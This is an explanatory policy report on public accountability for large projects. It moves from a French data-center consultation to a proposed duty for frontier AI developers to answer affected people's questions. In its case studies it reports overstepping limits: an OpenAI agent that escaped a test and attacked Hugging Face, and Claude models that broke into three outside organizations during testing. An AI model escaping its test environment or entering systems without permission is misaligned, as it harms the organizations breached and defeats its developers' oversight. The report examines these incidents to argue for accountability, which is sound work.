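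Fouju's new zoning was approved on July 23, and by August 28 the company had its environmental and building permits. By October 23, opponents had filed six legal challenges, according to Blot's *Réduire l'empreinte environnementale et climatique d'un méga centre de données*. *Quand les recours paralysent l'avenir* (2026), an opinion piece in Atlantico, accuses the challengers of putting France's AI investments at risk. Under French administrative law, a challenge does not stop construction unless a judge suspends the permit, so the company can keep building at its own risk while the cases continue.

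### Accountability without much consequence

The consultation met most of Bovens's requirements for accountability. The company explained its project, the public questioned it, and the guarantors published a judgment. The possibility of consequences was much weaker, because the guarantors had no power over the permits and the state, which controlled them, had an interest in the project.

The prefect, who represents the central government in the area, issued the environmental permits. The government had selected the site for Fast Track, a scheme that gives a few large electricity users a quicker grid connection. It also owned part of the company through the bank Bpifrance. Thierry Sommelet, a Bpifrance director, told a hearing at the Assemblée nationale that he represented the bank on Campus IA's board. This doesn't prove that officials ignored the evidence, but it gave residents good reason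 to doubt that the company could lose its permits over a bad answer. In July 2025, the member of parliament Arnaud Saint-Martin sent the industry minister a written question about the project. The government changed before the two-month deadline for a reply, and he got no answer.

In Marseille, by contrast, the developer had to convince a city that was prepared to refuse. On November 24, 2026, the city announced at a public meeting that it would refuse a building permit for a data center and logistics center planned by the British company Segro. The prefecture and the inquiry commissioner had both supported the project, according to *La Ville de Marseille refuse le permis de construire d'un data center* (Kopp, 2026). The refusal could still end up in court, and one case doesn't show that cities listen better than prefects.

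At Fouju, the company did add the two sessions and promise more public involvement. After an environmental group complained to France's rights ombudsman, the company also made its file readable for people with disabilities within 48 working hours. The new boundary was the most important design change, but it resulted from the bird survey and would probably have happened without a consultation.

The main features of the project stayed the same, including the site, the name, the total power and the three data centers in the first phase. During the consultation, the company said it planned to start construction in September 2026, and the local councils' timeline gives the same month.

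Meanwhile, the company kept signing contracts. On January 26, about a month before its reply was due, it announced its grid contract, which RTE (2026) describes as providing 240 megawatts by the end of 2027, 700 by the end of 2029 and up to 1,400 later. The consultation had presented a 700-megawatt connection by 2028, so the schedule that residents had discussed was already out of date. On June 2, three days after the inquiry closed and eight weeks before the environmental permits, Eiffage (2026) announced that it had won a contract worth more than €120 million for the main substation and shared infrastructure, calling this the beginning of the project's "operational phase."

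Developers often have to book equipment and builders long before they get a permit, and contracts like these may allow them to withdraw. But the guarantors were instructed to make sure that people could debate whether the project should happen at all, and each contract made dropping the project more expensive for the company.

In a debate at the Assemblée nationale, Saint-Martin said that Campus IA had set up the consultation "to enlist the population" in the project. The guarantors concluded that the public had been able to exercise its rights to information and participation. These views are compatible, because a well-run consultation can still have no chance of changing the main decision. The consultation was almost entirely for show on whether to build at Fouju, but it was more useful on the details. Residents got a clear commitment on water for the first phase, and the guarantors' opinion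 records which answers were missing. Lawyers and local councils can use both the commitment and the record of missing answers.

The councils also had some leverage because they owned the land. A seller can write conditions on noise, jobs or water into the sales contract and enforce them without waiting for the prefect. Residents facing a similar project should ask to see that contract before the sale.

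### Which projects must go to the commission

The draft decree of December 2024 would remove industrial projects from the list of projects that developers must refer to the CNDP. The government has also moved to take some power lines off the list. The list is part of a decree, so a government can change it without a vote in parliament.

Supporters of a shorter list want factories and grid connections built faster. They can point out that the public still gets an inquiry before permits are granted, and that Campus IA consulted people voluntarily. In September 2026, CNDP's *Communiqué de décisions* (2026) named guarantors for another project, Le Bosquel AI Factory, a computing center in northern France, under the same voluntary article.

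Opponents argue that participation is a right, which the French constitution's environmental charter guarantees for public decisions that affect the environment. Durand and Gillard write that developers are not free to choose whether the public takes part. But data center developers can choose whether to hold the early consultation, so a company that expects a hostile audience can skip it and go straight to the inquiry, when its design is largely finished.

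The Fouju dates weaken the argument about speed. The project went from announcement to construction in about 16 months, and the consultation didn't delay the planned start. But this is only one case, and the company controlled the schedule. A full public debate, like the one on EDF's reactors at Gravelines, would have taken months longer. Campus IA could cost up to three times as much as those reactors, but its consultation lasted six weeks. If data centers had been on the list, the CNDP could have ordered a full debate.

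The case also shows what the public could lose if power lines are removed from the list. People at Fouju could question RTE about the grid connection because RTE had joined the voluntary request. A separate consultation on the connection, under the prefect, was open only to selected local organizations. Without a duty to refer such projects, more of the early discussion could happen in consultations like that one, which residents can't attend.

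Shortening the list would make little direct difference to data centers, since they aren't on it. The Le Bosquel decision suggests this was still true in September 2026. The CNDP (2026) still describes referral as a legal obligation for the developers of large projects, so the simplest reform would be to add data centers above a certain power demand to the list. The threshold should count every phase planned for a site. Otherwise a developer could stay below it by applying for three data centers at a time, much as Indian mining companies seem to have split their leases to avoid hearings.

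## Questioning developers about the release of frontier models

California, New York and the European Union now require the largest AI developers to publish documents about their models and report some accidents to officials. None of these laws requires developers to answer questions from people their models affect. Illinois has a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which describes all three state laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

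The table compares California's SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The EU column includes the July 2025 code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | The same | General-purpose models; the strictest duties generally start at 10²⁵ operations |
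| What the public can read | A safety framework; for each new model, its intended uses and summaries of its risk assessments | The same | A summary of the training data; under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed to reduce risk |
| What only officials receive | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of risks from internal use | The same, but incident reports within 72 hours | A full safety report on each model; incident reports within 2 to 15 days |
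| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Duty to answer the public | None | None | None |

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the text of the California law, which comes closest to a duty to answer when it requires each model's report to include a "mechanism that enables a natural person to communicate with the frontier developer." An email address would probably satisfy this, whether or not anyone replied. People can also report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's. Both kinds of report are exempt from public records requests, and the office publishes only anonymized totals once a year. Only the attorney general can sue.

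SB 53 requires large developers to answer one group, their employees who work on safety. A developer must let these employees report dangers anonymously, and it must send whoever made the report monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done. A legislature could give hospitals and schools that report incidents the same right to updates.

The final text of New York's law, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires each large developer to name three contacts, but only for inquiries from government bodies. The state must leave the contacts' details out of the list of developers it publishes. The law also lets the new oversight office consider requiring developers to publish more, including information after a critical incident. The office could plausibly use this power to make a developer publish answers to questions about an accident, though a developer might object that replying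 to the public goes beyond publication.

In 2025, New York's legislature came closer to controlling releases by passing a bill that told companies to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) praised the bill for this provision. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed on March 27, 2026, described in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), replaced that text and has no such ban.

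In the EU, developers who sign the code send the AI Office a full report before they release a model. The code lists consulting communities as one way to study a model's effects, but doesn't require it. Anyone can complain to a national regulator about a breach of the AI Act. Once its rules on high-risk systems apply, the Act will also let people ask for an explanation when, for example, a bank uses such a system to refuse them a loan. But the bank, not the developer, must give that explanation, and it covers only that person's case.

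Supporters of the state laws have a reasonable case for starting with documents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and lets officials check their claims, so that later laws can draw on better evidence. But the public can't do any of the checking. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) adds that no California law requires developers to undergo outside audits or sets a standard that models must meet before release. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on mandatory outside verification. A New York State Senate bill, *S. 10373* (2026), also proposes third-party verification. Both would usefully add checking by experts, but neither would give affected people a way to question developers.

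### Who could write the duty

A city could do little to compel answers, because SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore couldn't fine a company for not attending a hearing on that subject.

Congress might also preempt state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on one House draft in June. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that followed in July, would set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Justice Department also has a task force that challenges state AI laws in court. SB 53 was still in force when Moses wrote in mid-November.

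Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would also override state laws, but would let the federal government block unsafe models. A duty to answer communities' questions would fit better with this draft than with any existing law, because officials deciding whether to block a model could wait until the company had replied.

### What differs from a building site

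Most of the hearings that have changed a project were backed by the power to refuse a permit. AI developers usually need no permission to release a model. New York's law bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement on their ownership and contacts. This requirement resembles a permit, but the law gives the office no grounds for rejecting a complete statement. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

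Organizers also can't use a map to identify the community that a model affects. Officials can send a notice to every household downstream of a mine, but a model can affect people and organizations in any country, including some that never use it, such as a company that an AI agent attacks. Organizers therefore have to start from a particular harm or use.

Releases are also frequent. Quebec's older rules gave people at least 30 days with the file before a hearing and at least 21 more between the question and opinion sessions, a minimum of 51 days in all. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, 2025, GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, and GPT-5.4 on March 5. The gaps were 56 and 28 days. If Quebec's timetable had started on each release date, even the minimum periods for GPT-5.2 would have ended only five days before GPT-5.3-Codex came out. GPT-5.4 would have come out before the question session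 on GPT-5.3-Codex had begun.

The last difference is that some of a developer's answers are dangerous. If a developer describes exactly which requests get past its safeguards, some people will try them, whereas nobody can use a mining company's explanation of how dust escapes from its trucks to make the dust worse.

### Three possible triggers

A session before every major release would take place while the company could still change or delay the model, which is when questions seem to do the most good. It would also be the most expensive option. At its early 2026 release pace, OpenAI would face six to thirteen sessions a year, and few members of the public would keep coming. The company could also influence what counts as major. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial.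 A company that wanted to avoid questions could ship many small updates, as happened with the split mining leases in India.

SB 53 requires large developers to review their safety frameworks every year, and a legislature could add a public question session to that review. Each company would publish its framework, recent risk reports and plans 30 days before the session. This would cost little without delaying any release, and people could ask about patterns across several models. The main weakness is that people might have to wait eleven months after a release to ask about it, when the answer could affect only later models.

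After an accident, or when a company opens a service to a new group such as minors, the affected people are easier to find and their questions are more concrete. A company can also wait 51 days before opening a service to children without falling far behind on its other products. The difficulty is defining which incidents count. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other harms generally have to come from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A duty to answer should have a much lower threshold, for example when a model enters somebody's computers without permission or when a child is seriously harmed.

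The best combination is probably a yearly session for each large developer, with extra sessions after an incident and before a service opens to minors. For ordinary releases, the developer would answer written questions within, say, 14 days, and would not have to delay the release. An independent chair would run the sessions and publish a log of the answers. Some participants would be chosen by lot, in addition to those who turn up. Nobody has tried this for AI, so the proposal rests on evidence from other fields.

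### The drug regulator's committees

The closest existing procedure for questioning a developer before a release is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) advisory committee meeting. When a company applies to sell a new drug, the FDA can refer the application to a committee of outside experts, often with a consumer or patient representative. The agency usually posts the briefing papers at least two business days before the meeting. The company and the agency's staff each present their analysis of the data, and the committee questions both. The agency must set aside at least an hour for an open public hearing, where patients, relatives and campaigners speak. The committee then usually votes on the agency's questions, and the agency makes the decision.

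Speakers at the open hearing can comment, but the company doesn't have to reply to them. It answers questions from the experts, who can take up a point a patient has raised. An AI version could let the public submit questions to the experts in advance and have the chair report which ones the company answered. People would also need more than two days to read the papers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually does what its advisory committees recommend. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) found that the agency's actions matched 88% of votes between 2010 and 2021. It approved 97% of the drugs that committees supported and about a third of those they opposed. An earlier study by Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, covering 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015, found less agreement,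 with the agency departing from 22% of recommendations. These rates don't measure the committees' influence, because the agency and the experts were looking at the same data and would often have agreed anyway.

The most famous disagreement was about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. In November 2020, none of the 11 committee members voted that the company's one successful trial was good enough evidence that the drug worked. The agency approved it the following June, and three members resigned. In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. The committee couldn't stop the approval, but its public objections probably made it easier for Medicare to be skeptical.

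The agency also decides whether to hold a meeting. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings on drugs in 2012 and 18 in 2021. A 2007 law requires the agency to refer a drug with a new active ingredient to a committee or explain in its decision letter why it didn't. A duty for AI developers could copy this rule by requiring the regulator to publish its reason for skipping a session.

No American regulator can yet block the release of a frontier model the way the FDA can block a drug. A company would have much less reason to prepare for a committee that isn't backed by a regulator with that power.

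### Families of minors who used Character.AI

Character.AI let people chat with invented characters and accepted users as young as 13 in most countries. In October 2024, Megan Garcia of Florida sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had talked with one of its chatbots for months. Other families later sued.

If the company had been required to answer questions in public before it opened the service to teenagers, parents could have asked how it checked ages, what a character would do if a child talked about self-harm, whether a parent would find out, and which specialists in child development had reviewed the design. After the first lawsuit, they could have asked how many minors had talked to characters about self-harm in the past month and what the company had done about it. Parents could ask these factual questions without understanding how a language model works.

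When Garcia sued, the company announced new safeguards, such as a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line. In December 2024 it announced a separate, more restricted model for users under 18, and by November 25, 2025 it had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats. In these announcements, the company told parents what would change but gave them no way to find out what had happened before or to challenge its account.

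In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they measured and limited harm to children from their chatbots. The order resembled a written interrogatory, but the answers went to the commission. Families suing Character.AI could also have obtained documents through their lawsuits, but in January 2026 several agreed to settle with the company and with Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology. A settlement can be the best result for a family, though it usually means the public never hears the evidence.

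The company ended open-ended chats for minors about 13 months after the first lawsuit. By then it also faced pressure from the commission and from senators who wanted to ban AI companions for minors, so it is unclear which of these led to the decision. Public questions might have led the company to act sooner, or it might have given reassuring answers that it sincerely believed.

SB 53 would probably not have helped, because its definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover harm to one child at a time, and a small company may never train a model large enough to be covered. California's separate law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is more relevant. It requires operators to publish how they handle users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people who are harmed sue. But parents still can't ask why a safeguard failed. For services open to minors, a duty to answer should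 depend on the number of young users, whatever the company's revenue or computing power.

### Organizations that AI models broke into

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The agent turned out to be OpenAI's and had escaped from a test. Fortune (2026) reported that on July 23 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack and said the company was still investigating. OpenAI promised to publish a technical report after a review with outside advisers. At that point neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

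An unfinished investigation is a good reason not to answer some questions, such as why the model behaved as it did, but a weaker reason to withhold the date, the number of organizations affected or whether the tests had stopped. A rule could require developers to disclose those basic facts within a few days and answer the remaining questions at a second session, on a fixed date after the investigation.

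Anthropic's case is a better test, because the organizations might not have known they had anything to ask about. On July 23 the company started searching its test records for signs that its Claude models had reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next, according to Anthropic. It tried to notify the three organizations on July 27 and had reached only two of them when it went public on July 30. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 test runs.

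The organizations could have asked how long the model had been in their systems, what it had read or copied, whether Anthropic still held any of their data, and who would pay for the cleanup. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a misconfiguration in a test environment that an outside firm had supplied, and explained that the models had been running without the usual safeguards against misuse. In September the company added that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real. These statements covered the general cause, but an organization that wants to know about its own data needs a specific answer, and it may not want that answer published. It should therefore have a right to a private reply, with a public summary that doesn't name it.

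At a question session in June, asking whether Claude had ever broken into an outside system would probably not have uncovered the incidents, because Anthropic didn't know about them and could honestly have said it was unaware of any. Asking how the company would know, and when it had last checked, would have been much more useful. The search found all three incidents in about a day, so the company could have run it in response to a question.

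Both companies' incidents happened in tests. SB 53 doesn't count giving a model to an outside firm for evaluation as deployment, so a duty tied only to releases would have missed them. Neither company reported any deaths or injuries, so the incidents probably also fell outside most of the law's definition of a critical safety incident. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

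With no other place to demand answers, people have gone to court. On November 12, advocacy groups sued several large AI companies to freeze their models, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026). Three days later, the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. These cases may force the companies to answer in detail, but they could take years, and in the second case the attorney general chooses the questions.

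### Objections

A public session could give attackers useful information or reveal the results of expensive research to competitors. For written documents, SB 53 already lets a developer black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. A question session could similarly include a closed part for the chair and a few cleared experts, followed by a public summary. The FDA also closes parts of its committee meetings to protect commercial secrets.

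The California rule is weak because it lets the developer decide what to black out without anyone's approval. The chair should rule on each refusal in writing, as Quebec's energy board does. The public could learn that a model helped testers with a dangerous task, how often this happened and whether the company had fixed it, without learning what the testers typed. In the few cases where even this summary would reveal too much, the chair should be able to delay it for a fixed period, such as 90 days.

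The First Amendment limits what American governments can compel a company to say. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a state can generally require a business to disclose purely factual, uncontroversial information about its own services if the requirement serves a legitimate purpose and isn't too burdensome. Courts are much stricter when a state demands opinions. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against two of the state's laws on these grounds. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* required online businesses to write reports on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. The law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* required social media companies to explain how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech.

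A duty to answer is therefore safest if it covers only facts. "How many accounts belong to people under 18?" is much easier to defend in court than "Is your chatbot good for children?" The chair could still ask the second question, but let the company decline and record the refusal. A requirement to disclose break-ins should hold up, because every state already requires companies to tell people about certain data breaches. A state could also make answering a condition of its contracts with AI companies, though courts limit how far a government can use contracts to control what a company says elsewhere. A law that ignored this objection could be blocked in court for years.

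Companies will send well-trained speakers with rehearsed answers, as they do elsewhere. Follow-up questions and a second day of questioning help. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. An answer at a session would presumably count as a statement, so a company that rehearsed a false one would risk a fine. But the fine is at most $1 million, and evasive answers aren't false. Having the chair mark incomplete answers in the public log would probably work better.

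A 51-day wait before every release would handicap a company whose rivals release a new model every month or two, which is a good reason not to require one. A yearly session would not delay a release, and neither would a session held after an incident. Only the wait before opening a service to minors would delay a product, and it would apply to every company offering such a service in the state, wherever the company is based. Developers also accept short delays when they see a reason. OpenAI twice postponed an open model in the summer of 2025, the second time for extra safety tests, and released it in August.

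Most people can't tell whether a test for dangerous biological knowledge was well designed. Experts who work for the public should therefore get part of the session, as at an FDA committee, and affected groups should get money to hire their own experts. But many of the questions in the two test cases didn't need an expert; for example, a parent can judge whether "we don't check ages" is an acceptable answer.

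### Proposals and voluntary exercises

The best-known proposals for controlling releases give the power to officials. *Safe before sale* (2023), a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, recommended FDA-style approval points for the most capable models. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2025 that would bar developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in a federal testing program, with fines of at least $1 million a day. Neither proposal centers on questions from the public, but both would create decisions that could include a public question session.

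A few proposals would give the public some control. A statement that the Future of Life Institute organized in October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is both broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in." It didn't explain how to measure this. *Toward Democracy Levels for AI*, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, is more practical. It grades how far a company has handed a decision over to a democratic process, from no role for the public to a binding one. The duty proposed here would rank low on such a scale because the company would still decide.

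Developers have also asked the public for advice voluntarily. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers trained a small model on the resulting rules and found it about as capable as one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and less biased on a standard test. Anthropic didn't release that model, but it added one principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the rules for its next generation of commercial models.

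OpenAI paid ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic methods. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave, compared their views with its written rules, and made some small changes to the wording. Both companies chose the subject and decided which advice to take, and neither asked the public whether or when to release a model.

The largest change came from angry customers. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model that many people were attached to. The next day, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and some of his staff took questions on Reddit, where users pressed them to bring it back. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, but withdrew it again in February 2026. The Reddit exchange was close to a question session, and it worked quickly because the people asking could cancel their subscriptions.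 The parents of a 14-year-old with a free account, or a company that a model has broken into, can't put that pressure on a developer.
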